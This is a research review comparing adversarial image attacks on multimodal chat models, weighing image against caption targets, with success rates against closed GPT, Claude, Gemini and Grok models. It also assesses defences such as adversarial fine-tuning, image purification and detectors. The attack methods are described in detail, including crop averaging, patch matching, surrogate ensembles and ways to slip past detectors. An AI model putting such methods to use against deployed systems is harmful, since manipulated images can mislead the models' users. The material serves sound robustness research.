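Wang, Luo and colleagues ran Chain of Attack as a baseline on six victim models. The table compares its success rates with those of the ordinary image target on intact images and after JPEG compression at quality 75.

| Victim | Intact, image target | Intact, Chain of Attack | JPEG, image target | JPEG, Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 72.1% | 73.2% | 51.2% | 56.8% |
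| BLIP-2 | 82.8% | 80.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 84.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% | 15.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 81.0% | 78.7% | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA | 61.0% | 42.4% | 11.4% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.6% | 10.6% | 3.5% | 1.7% |

On intact images, Chain of Attack beat the image target only on UniDiffuser, by a margin that could easily be due to chance, and it trailed by almost 19 points on LLaVA. It beat the ordinary caption target on all six victim models. Mixing in a picture therefore clearly helps an attacker who would otherwise use only a caption, but Chain of Attack gave little or no benefit to an attacker who already had the picture.

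Chain of Attack also caused more wrong answers of any kind than the image target did on every victim model. On LLaVA-NeXT, for example, its fooling rate was 60.3% against 49.9%, although it hit the target less often. The penalty may be responsible, since it pushes the image away from the original whether or not the image gets closer to the target.

Compression changed the ranking on three victims that share an image encoder (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4), and so did reducing each colour value to 4 bits. After the colour reduction, Chain of Attack succeeded on 56.4% of images on BLIP-2, compared with 42.6% for the image target. On these three victims, Chain of Attack was less fragile under such processing than the image target, although the researchers describe Chain of Attack as fragile.

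The two groups' results for UniDiffuser are hard to reconcile. Xie and colleagues' attack raised the response score from 0.700 to 0.752, but the two attacks scored 0.697 and 0.698 in the rerun. A badly chosen weight can't explain this, because even the worst of the five weights in the original test scored 0.712. The surrogates may have differed, since the rerun probably used UniDiffuser's own encoder. A mixed target might help more when the encoders don't match, but neither group tested that directly.

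Captioning the image at every step slows the attack. In the rerun, Chain of Attack took 18.4 seconds per image, more than six times as long as the image-target attack.

### Adding text to several pictures

Wang, Luo and colleagues' own attack combines a caption term with similarity to five generated pictures. Their ablation starts with the caption target and keeps it in every variant, so we can't tell what the caption adds to the pictures. The ablation does isolate the attack's second text term.

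This term compares image and text at several depths inside CLIP. The attack takes the image encoder's class token at three layers and multiplies it by the matrix that CLIP normally applies only after the last layer. It does the same with the text encoder's vector at a corresponding depth, then pulls the two results together. Since CLIP's training compares only the final vectors, there was little reason to expect this to work, but the success rates show that it did:

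| Terms in the objective | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| Caption, also at three depths | 78.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Caption and five pictures | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Caption, also at three depths, and five pictures | 83.7% | 85.1% | 65.3% |

The second row uses no target image, yet its success rates match or slightly exceed those of the ordinary image target in the previous table. This weakens the argument that a caption can usefully guide only the final embedding. The extra comparisons might work by stopping the optimiser from relying on shortcuts in the last few layers, but nobody has tested that explanation.

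Once the five pictures were included, the same text term added 0.5 points on UniDiffuser and 1.8 on BLIP-2 but subtracted 0.8 on LLaVA. It changed results by at most one point when the attack also matched the pictures' intermediate layers. In these tests, the benefits of the additional text and the pictures mostly overlapped. Either one improved on a plain caption target, but using both was hardly better than using the pictures alone.

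### Contrast with the original image

Several newer attacks pull the altered image toward one thing and push it away from another. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MPCAttack, which starts from a target picture instead of a caption. The chat model InternVL3 describes the target picture and the original photograph, but not the altered image, and CLIP's text encoder turns the descriptions into embeddings. The attack then blends each picture's embedding with that of its description, giving the picture's embedding a weight of 0.6.

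The caption here can't add anything that is missing from the picture. At most it emphasises the details that a chat model included. Its influence is also limited because the blend is only one of three equally weighted parts of the objective, and the other two compare image features from InternVL3 and DINOv2.

Li, Xu and colleagues did vary the weight on text, including a version with none. Averaged over four open victims, some text worked better than none, but too much made the attack worse. This is the most direct evidence that adding text to a picture target can help. However, removing the text took out the descriptions of both the target and the original, so the benefit could come from either. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they used one weight for all victims.

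The balance between attraction to the target and repulsion from the original had a large effect. At the best setting tested, the attack succeeded on an average of 65.6% of images across the four open victim models. The rate fell to 25.8% when the loss put too much emphasis on repulsion, and to 49.1% when it put too much on attraction. Some contrast with the original therefore seems useful even when the target is mainly visual.

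Chain of Attack succeeded on only 0.1% to 0.3% of ImageNet photographs against the same victims. The comparison favours MPCAttack, which had a perturbation budget of 16 and several surrogates, while each baseline kept its original settings. But it shows that a mixed target doesn't make an attack with a single CLIP surrogate transfer to newer chat models.

The caption term in *Grounding-Driven Attack* had a clearer separate effect. But that attack is untargeted, so the result doesn't show that a caption helps steer the model's answer toward chosen content.

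Two other recent attacks use contrast between images and texts. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) describes a loss that pushes an image away from its matching texts and toward texts for other images, so that a search system retrieves the wrong ones. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) repeatedly disrupts the match between images and texts, and varies the inputs to make the attack depend less on one model. Both attacks are designed to break matches, so their success rates don't measure whether adding a caption to a target image helps.

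## What do attacks on closed chat models match now?

The leading published attacks on commercial chat models all change the image so that its features move closer to those of a target picture. Of the seven discussed here, only MPCAttack also uses a caption, and that caption just describes the target picture. The attacks differ mainly in which image features they compare: embeddings of whole images, embeddings of crops, or patch tokens.

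### Matching crops

In March 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues examined why three earlier attacks had failed on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0. The pixel changes in the failed images followed a nearly uniform distribution, which they took as a sign that the perturbations contained no clear details of the target. The models also sometimes called the picture "blurry" or "abstract" without saying what it showed, which supports this explanation. These vague answers made up 45% to 76% of the failures on Gemini 2.0 but only 6% to 29% on the other two models, so the explanation fits Gemini best. All three attacks used target pictures, so using a picture as the target evidently doesn't guarantee that its details end up in the altered image.

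M-Attack takes a random crop of the altered image at every step, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding toward that of the target picture. The overlap between successive crops keeps the added content consistent, and the parts that don't overlap add new details. Cropping the altered image was essential, but the attack worked well whether the target picture was cropped or whole. Comparing the two images without cropping either one produced the highest similarity on the surrogate models and the lowest success rate on the victim models.

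M-Attack succeeded on more than 90% of images against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In its keyword test, people write a few keywords for each target image, and the scores are the shares of answers that match at least a quarter, at least half, or all of them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues, from the same group, presented a revised attack, M-Attack-V2, in February 2026. They had found that two overlapping crops produce almost unrelated gradients for the pixels they share. Even with the target held fixed, the cosine similarity between the two gradients fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped below 80%. They attribute this to the vision transformer's fixed grid, because moving a crop by a few pixels changes what falls into each square and therefore how the squares influence one another. In a ResNet, which has no such grid, the gradients stayed consistent when the crops overlapped widely.

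M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from several crops before each step. Write gₖ for the gradient from crop k, μ for the part that all crops share and ξₖ for the part peculiar to that crop. The average over K crops is

(1/K) Σₖ gₖ = μ + (1/K) Σₖ ξₖ

If the unshared parts are unrelated to one another, they largely cancel and their variance falls by a factor of K, while the shared part remains. In practice, the similarity between the gradients of successive steps rose from almost zero to about 0.2.

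Cropping the target picture, by contrast, changes the attack's target embedding from one step to the next. M-Attack-V2 therefore keeps the target picture nearly whole and relies on the similar photographs described earlier.

### Matching patches

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, extended their FOA-Attack of 2025. Both versions match the global embedding of the target picture and also its patch tokens. Since neighbouring squares often contain much the same thing, the attack first sorts each image's patch tokens into a few groups and represents each group by its average. It then decides how strongly to match each group in the altered image with each group in the target picture. Write xᵢ for the groups in the altered image, yⱼ for those in the target, and Pᵢⱼ for the weight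 on each match. The attack tries to reduce

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ [1 − cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)]

FOA-Attack requires every group to be matched in full, so a patch of sky must be paired with something even if the target picture has no sky. Part of the optimisation then goes toward a resemblance that other encoders may not detect. The October 2026 version gives less weight to groups without a good counterpart. It also varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered image during the attack, so that the perturbation can't depend on one rendering.

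In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May 2026), Yuan, Mao and colleagues argue that averaged groups of patch features mostly repeat what the global embedding already contains. Their attack instead separates the patch tokens into components that change slowly from patch to patch and components that change quickly, and matches only the strongest of the quickly changing components. For the pixel changes, it weakens the finest patterns in the gradient, since these are more likely to be specific to the surrogate.

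Yuan and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 pairs of photographs and target pictures. It succeeded on 44.5% of pairs against GPT-5.4, 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash. M-Attack-V2 reached 37.9%, 64.5% and 47.5%, but they had turned off its additional photographs so that every attack used a single target picture. The new attack's lead over the complete M-Attack-V2 may be smaller. Letting the attacked models reason before answering changed the new attack's success rates by less than three percentage points.

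### One pattern for many photographs

The attacks above make a new perturbation for each photograph. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, looked for a single perturbation that would turn any photograph into an adversarial image for a given target picture. They computed each perturbation from 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others.

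Perturbations from the ordinary attacks didn't carry over to new photographs. FOA-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 93.0% on the photographs it had used and 3.3% on new ones. Lu and colleagues' method, published in January 2026, reached 61.7% on unseen photographs for GPT-4o, 56.7% for Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% for Claude. It compares the altered photographs with several crops of the target picture at once and concentrates on the patch tokens that already resemble the target. It also starts from a pattern developed through earlier practice on other targets.

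The table lists the seven attacks in order of publication. For FOA-Attack, it gives the average from Jia and colleagues' later test.

| Attack | Date | Features matched | Success on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | March 2025 | Embeddings of crops | Over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 |
| FOA-Attack | 2025 | Global embedding and grouped patch tokens | 39.7% on average over six models |
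| Lu and colleagues | January 2026 | Global embeddings of several crops, and selected patch tokens | 61.7% on GPT-4o, 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 |
| M-Attack-V2 | February 2026, later revised | Embeddings of crops, with additional target photographs | 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| MPCAttack | March 2026 | Image features from three kinds of model, partly blended with a caption | 88.0% on GPT-5, 8.2% on Claude 3.5 |
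| Yuan and colleagues | May 2026 | Global embedding and fast-changing patch components | 44.5% on GPT-5.4, 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Jia and colleagues | October 2026 | Global embedding and grouped patch tokens | 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 |

These percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because the victims differ and so do the definitions of success. A judge rates the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1. The threshold for success is about 0.3 for M-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and Lu and colleagues' attack, and about 0.5 for Yuan and colleagues' and Jia and colleagues' attacks.

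### Results on the newest models

The revised version of Zhao, Li and colleagues' paper has the most recent victims. Their largest test used 1,000 pairs and a perturbation budget of 16:

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 36% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26% | 33% | 52% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32% | 24% | 61% | 17% |
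| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 78% | 88% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 91% | 97% | 51% |

The ordinary image target, computed on a single surrogate, succeeded on 1% to 4% of the same pairs. The last column shows how much the results depend on the loose definition of success. On the three GPT-6 models, M-Attack-V2 counted as successful on more than half of the images, but fewer than one in five answers mentioned every keyword on the list.

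Attack success rates on older models are a poor guide to rates on newer ones, which can be higher or lower. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' smaller tests, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on every image against GPT-5 but on 60% against GPT-6 Astra. Against Claude, its success rate rose from 67% on version 3.7 to 97% on Sonnet 5.5. The judge changed between the older and newer tests, which may account for part of these differences but is unlikely to explain why the rates moved in opposite directions.

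Jia and colleagues tested five other recent models in August 2026, with 1,000 pairs each. Their attack succeeded on 55.7% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average of 66.7% is more informative than the 75.0% they report for six slightly older models, because they chose several of the attack's settings by looking at those six models' answers, which a strict transfer attack doesn't allow.

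These attacks also withstand compression much better than the ordinary image target. In a test with 100 pairs per model, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack from 85.5% to 80.3%. A learned method for cleaning images lowered it to 58.7%.

Most of the attacks need twice the perturbation budget of the earlier comparisons. When Zhao, Li and colleagues reduced the budget from 16 to 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images against the three GPT-6 models, but at 4 it succeeded on no more than 20%. People who knew that some images had been altered spotted 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16 and 27% at 8.

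### Did anyone try a caption instead?

The preference for image targets comes largely from a 2023 test by Zhao, Pang and colleagues. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite that test as showing that matching images with images works better than matching them with text, and call this "a principle adopted by subsequent research". Zhao, Li and colleagues cite it for the same point, and Yuan and colleagues treat image-to-image matching as the standard setting. But the 2023 test used only open models, and results for the two targets differed clearly and reliably on just three of them.

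None of the main comparisons by Zhao, Li and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, or Jia and colleagues includes two attacks that differ only in whether the target is an image or a caption. Lu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison on closed models. They compared a universal attack that uses a target image with Xu and colleagues' universal attack, which uses target text. Each cell gives the result for the text target first and the image target second, on unseen photographs.

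| Victim | Success rate | At least one keyword matched | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.9% / 38.0% | 14.1% / 37.5% | 0.05 / 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 21.1% / 36.8% | 18.6% / 40.2% | 0.05 / 0.17 |
| Claude | 10.9% / 8.7% | 9.4% / 9.5% | 0.03 / 0.05 |

The picture target was clearly ahead on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The text target's higher success rate on Claude means little, since it did no better on keywords and worse on average similarity. But the two attacks differ in much more than their targets. Xu and colleagues designed the text-target attack to use a single CLIP surrogate and to work on many kinds of vision model, including image classifiers, search systems and image generators, whereas Lu and colleagues built the picture-target attack from FOA-Attack, which is aimed specifically at closed chat models. The text target's results on GPT-4o are also odd, because its success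 rate was lower on the photographs used to make the pattern than on unseen ones (15.0% against 17.9%), even though more of the answers for those photographs matched a keyword.

The scoring also favours picture targets. In most of these studies, the victim model describes both the altered image and the target picture, and the judge compares the two descriptions. An attack that uses the picture can get credit for matching details that a short caption leaves out. In 2023 the attacker started with a sentence and generated a picture to match it, but in these studies the picture is the goal, so a caption is at best an incomplete description of it.

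Two groups compared MPCAttack, whose target includes a caption, with M-Attack-V2, which uses only pictures, on the same surrogates. Zhao, Li and colleagues, who were testing their own attack, found that M-Attack-V2 led by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models and that the two were within a point on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jia and colleagues, who had developed neither attack, found the two within 1.5 points on all eight GPT and Claude models they tested, while MPCAttack led by 15 to 17 points on three Gemini models. These comparisons give only weak, indirect evidence about whether a caption helps, because the two groups got different winners and the caption affects only part of MPCAttack's target. Li, Xu and colleagues' test of the weight on text, described earlier, used open models.

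Chain of Attack, which mixes a caption with a picture throughout, succeeded on only about 0.1% of images when Jia and colleagues tested it on six closed models, even though it used the same five surrogates and budget as the new attack. This isn't good evidence against captions either, because ordinary image targets have also failed on closed models and Chain of Attack lacks most of the newer techniques.

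### Which improvements need a picture?

Many of those techniques don't depend on the kind of target. The table shows what happened when researchers added one to an attack or removed one. The third column shows whether an attacker could in principle use the technique with a caption.

| Technique | Success without and with it | Usable with a caption? |
|---|---|---|
| Three surrogates instead of one | 6% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4; 23% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
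| Carrying over the direction of earlier steps | 38.0% to 60.0%, average of three models | Yes |
| Varying brightness and colour | 67.5% to 85.5%, average of six models | Yes |
| Averaging over crops of the altered image | 57% to 68% on GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Matching grouped patch tokens | 69.2% to 85.5%, average of six models | No |
| Matching fast-changing patch components | 38.7% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4; 74.0% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 | No |
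| Adding InternVL3 and DINOv2 as surrogates | 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra; 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol | Not as used here |

(The first, second and sixth rows come from Yuan and colleagues, the third and fifth from Jia and colleagues, and the other two from Zhao, Li and colleagues. Many of the figures are based on only 100 pairs per model, so differences of a few points are uncertain.)

The largest gain came from using several surrogates, which Wu and colleagues' caption-based attack on web agents also did. Image targets have an advantage in the last three rows because a caption has no patch tokens to match and DINOv2 has no text encoder to process one. That advantage varies a great deal. Matching patches added 16 points in Jia and colleagues' test but only 3 to 6 in Yuan and colleagues'. In Lu and colleagues' universal attack, adding patch matching to the other improvements gained one point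 on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 and lost almost two on Claude.

Jia and colleagues' attack still succeeded on 69.2% of images when it dropped patch matching and matched only global embeddings. On its CLIP surrogates, an attacker could replace the target picture's global embedding with a caption's and change nothing else. The high success rates on closed models therefore show that a well-built attack works with a picture as the target, but not that the same attack would fail with a caption.

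## Should a defence anchor image embeddings to images or to captions?

People who defend an image encoder face much the same choice as people who attack it. In adversarial training, the standard defence, they repeatedly attack the encoder and adjust its weights so that the altered images still get the right embeddings. To define what counts as right, they need an anchor, which can be the embedding of either the unaltered image or a text about it.

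TeCoA, introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022), anchors image embeddings to text. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), uses the unaltered image as the anchor instead.

### What each loss preserves

Write x̃ for the attacked version of a training image x, y for its class, and tₖ for the phrase "a photo of" followed by the kth class name. At each step, the attack looks for the x̃ within the budget that makes the loss largest, and the training then lowers that loss. For TeCoA, the loss is

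−log [ exp(f(x̃)·g(t_y)) / Σₖ exp(f(x̃)·g(tₖ)) ]

This is essentially half of CLIP's own loss, with class names instead of captions. For FARE, write F(x) for the encoder's output before scaling to length 1, and F₀(x) for the original CLIP's output. The loss is

|F(x̃) − F₀(x)|²

which involves no labels and no text encoder.

TeCoA's loss is low whenever the image embedding is clearly more similar to the right class name than to the others on the list, wherever the embedding ends up. It also ignores the embedding's length, although LLaVA uses the encoder's output without normalizing its length. FARE's loss penalizes changes in both direction and length. This also limits changes in the image's similarity to text, because Schlarmann and colleagues proved that its cosine similarity with any caption can change by at most 2|F(x) − F₀(x)| / |F₀(x)|.

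On unaltered ImageNet images, the average squared distance from the original CLIP's embeddings was 293 for TeCoA and 48 for FARE. Under attack at a budget of 4, it was 335 for TeCoA, 82 for FARE and 904 for ordinary CLIP. The attack moved TeCoA's embeddings only a little further, but they were already far from the embeddings a chat model is built to use.

FARE's loss covers only the class token, even though LLaVA reads the patch tokens. Including all the tokens in the loss brought no improvement, which fits Mei and colleagues' finding that it is hard to disturb one kind of token without disturbing the other.

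### The two anchors inside chat models

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open chat model, without retraining anything else. The attacker had full access to the model and tried to cause any wrong answer. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then under attack at budgets of 2 and 4. TeCoA and FARE were both trained at a budget of 4.

| Chat model | Encoder | MS-COCO captions (CIDEr) | Question accuracy (VQAv2) |
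|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 |
| LLaVA | TeCoA | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 |
| LLaVA | FARE | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 |
| OpenFlamingo | Ordinary CLIP | 79.7 / 1.5 / 1.1 | 48.5 / 1.8 / 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo | TeCoA | 66.9 / 28.5 / 21.6 | 44.8 / 23.6 / 21.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE | 74.1 / 30.9 / 22.8 | 46.1 / 23.6 / 21.0 |

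FARE gives clearly better results on clean images and better captions under attack, but TeCoA matches or slightly beats it on questions about attacked images. FARE's lead under attack may come mostly from its higher clean scores. At a budget of 4, LLaVA kept 40% of its clean caption score under attack with either encoder, and on questions it kept 50% with TeCoA and 45% with FARE. For encoders trained at a budget of 2, FARE kept the larger share in some tests and TeCoA in others.

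Targeted attacks didn't show a clear difference between the two anchors either. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six exact sentences, such as one telling the user to sell their stocks, on 25 images each. With ordinary CLIP, the attack succeeded every time. It never succeeded with either encoder trained at a budget of 4. With those trained at 2, it succeeded on five of 150 images for TeCoA and three for FARE, all at the larger attack budget. These attacks optimised the chat model's output directly, so they used neither an image target nor a caption target. Requiring the exact sentence also makes success hard.

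The transfer test is closer to the attacks in the earlier comparisons. Adversarial images computed on OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP cut LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 when LLaVA also used ordinary CLIP. The score was 93.5 with TeCoA and 108.8 with FARE. FARE's lead of 15 points is about the same as its lead on clean images. Both encoders made these images nearly harmless, but an attacker could use the robust encoder as the surrogate instead, since its weights are public.

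These results support one premise of the argument from the attack evidence, that chat models depend on image embeddings staying where they were when the rest of the model was trained. TeCoA moved the embeddings, and LLaVA's captions got worse even without an attack. A caption target may do similar damage by moving an embedding out of the region where the embeddings of photographs lie. But the results don't show that an image anchor makes the encoder inherently harder to attack.

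### Captions instead of class names

TeCoA and FARE used the same ImageNet photographs, so different images can't explain the result. Schlarmann and colleagues also checked that their training settings didn't disadvantage TeCoA. On a smaller CLIP model, their version of TeCoA classified 70.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 54.6% for the original. A more serious confound is that TeCoA's text was only a class name, which leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

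In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained every encoder on MS-COCO and tried whole captions as anchors. They pulled each attacked image toward its own caption and away from the most similar other caption in the batch. The table gives average scores at an attack budget of 2, with LLaVA as the chat model.

| Anchor | Image classification by CLIP | Captions (CIDEr) | Question accuracy |
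|---|---|---|---|
| Class name (TeCoA) | 26.9% | 26.6 | 26.1% |
| Caption | 33.7% | 30.1 | 24.2% |
| Clean image (FARE) | 37.7% | 39.2 | 29.0% |
| Clean image and caption | 38.9% | 41.5 | 30.1% |

Captions were better anchors than class names on two of the three measures, but the clean image beat both on all three. This is the best evidence for an image anchor, because the photographs were the same and the text was much richer. However, there are no clean scores for the caption anchor alone, so we can't tell whether it resisted attacks less well or did more damage to the encoder before any attack.

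Adding the caption to the image anchor helped only slightly. The researchers compared settings on these same scores. With other settings, the combined method's caption score ranged from 38.3 to 41.5, so some versions did worse than the image anchor alone. FARE still scored higher on clean images, with 82.7 against 80.8 on captions and 48.1% against 47.5% on questions.

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from combining the two anchors. The method trains one encoder with each anchor, lets each learn from the other's embeddings, and keeps a running average of their weights. The resulting encoder, CARE, was also trained on ImageNet at a budget of 4, so its LLaVA results can be compared with those in the first table. Its caption scores were 103.6, 59.2 and 40.5, close to FARE's. Its question accuracy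 was 66.3%, 46.3% and 34.8%, two points below FARE on clean images but four to six points above it under attack. An attacker with full access and a budget of only 2 still removes more than 40% of CARE's caption score.

Text anchors do better when the task compares images with the same texts used as anchors. On ImageNet at a budget of 4, TeCoA, which anchors to text, classified 44.3% of images correctly, and FARE, which anchors to images, classified 33.3%. On 13 other datasets they were almost equal, at 31.9% and 32.4%. This resembles the attack results, where caption targets worked best on systems that compare embeddings.

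Recent work has mostly tried to improve the text or to combine it with an image anchor. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) replaces TeCoA's fixed phrase with richer descriptions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that CLIP's original kind of loss didn't help with ImageNet class names but clearly helped with images and texts from the web. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) introduced a method that uses the text encoder's responses to set a limit on how far each image's embedding may drift. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes training the text encoder to resist attacks as well, but that can't directly help a chat model like LLaVA, which doesn't use that encoder.

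### Rebuilding the image first

Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and cleans the image before encoding. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, rebuild each image ten times with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it with some random variation. They then run the rest of the system on every version and take the most common answer.

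They tested this on ImageBind, using images from Zhang and colleagues' caption-target attack. A generator made a new picture from each image's embedding, and a classifier labelled that picture:

| Image given to ImageBind | Attacker's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 0% | 42% |
| Clean, ten rebuilds and a vote | 0% | 46% |
| Attacked, no defence | 62% | 0% |
| Attacked, JPEG compression | 0% | 25% |
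| Attacked, random geometric shift | 0% | 32% |
| Attacked, one rebuild | 0% | 22% |
| Attacked, ten rebuilds and a vote | 0% | 43% |

The defence stopped the attack and restored accuracy to the level of clean images. But JPEG compression also stopped the attack, so the drop from 62% to 0% is better evidence of how fragile the attacked images were than of how well the defence works. A single rebuild recovered fewer correct labels than compression did, so most of the defence's advantage seems to come from the vote. Akbarian and colleagues don't report a vote over ten transformations that take little compute.

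Akbarian and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the autoencoder and optimises the image through it. Most attacks reached a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the target label in under 1,000 steps without the defence, but none did in 3,000 steps with it, and most stayed below 0.19. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they attribute the failure partly to disrupted gradients, and an attack that fails for this reason might succeed with a better gradient estimate, such as one averaged over many random rebuilds. They report no attack on the vote itself, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the setting as one in which the attacker can't optimise through the autoencoder.

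Low-compute transformations are less useful against an attacker who prepares for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that, in tests on web pages, a diffusion-based cleaning method kept 78% accuracy against perturbations hardened for the web, while comparable low-compute transformations kept at most 28%. Cleaning an image by shrinking it to 256 by 256 pixels also makes the victim model worse at reading text in it. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid unnecessary cleaning by adding noise only until the image's embedding stabilises, then removing it with a diffusion model.

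### Does either target get past defences more easily?

No published defence seems to have been tested against both an image target and a caption target under the same conditions. Akbarian and colleagues used only caption targets. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, tested the ordinary image target, M-Attack and a third attack, but no caption target. This omission may go back to Zhao and colleagues, who left the caption target out of their combined attack because it had transferred poorly.

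Kadvil and colleagues measured how similar LLaVA's captions were to human-written ones. Attacks with an image target lowered the similarity from 0.722 to 0.268. FARE raised it to 0.570, and their own defence raised it to 0.716. Their defence checks whether an image's embedding stays stable when the image is cropped, blurred, compressed or partly masked. If it doesn't, a language model combines the captions of the different versions. On clean images, FARE lowered the similarity to 0.672, while their defence left it unchanged.

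How well a defence works can depend more on how the attack was built than on what it targets. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops as the defence, similarity rose to 0.716 under the ordinary image-target attack but stayed at 0.359 under M-Attack, the same as with no defence. Both attacks use image targets, but M-Attack also uses random crops to build its adversarial images, which prepares them for this defence.

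Some detectors should still catch caption-target attacks more easily than image-target ones. Zhao and colleagues' caption-target images had image-caption scores well above the normal range on the surrogate encoder, but their image-target images didn't. A defender who used that encoder to score each image against the victim's answer could flag many successful caption-target attacks, but few image-target ones.

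*MirrorCheck* (2024) describes a detector with a similar bias. It generates a new picture from the victim's answer and compares the picture's embedding with the input's. After a successful image-target attack, the two embeddings could match closely on the surrogate's encoder, because the attack pulled the input toward a picture like that. The detector therefore uses several encoders, in case the attacker used one of them. A caption-target image should match less well on the surrogate's encoder. Nobody seems to have tested this difference, and an attacker could reduce it by stopping a caption-target attack once its score reaches the normal range.
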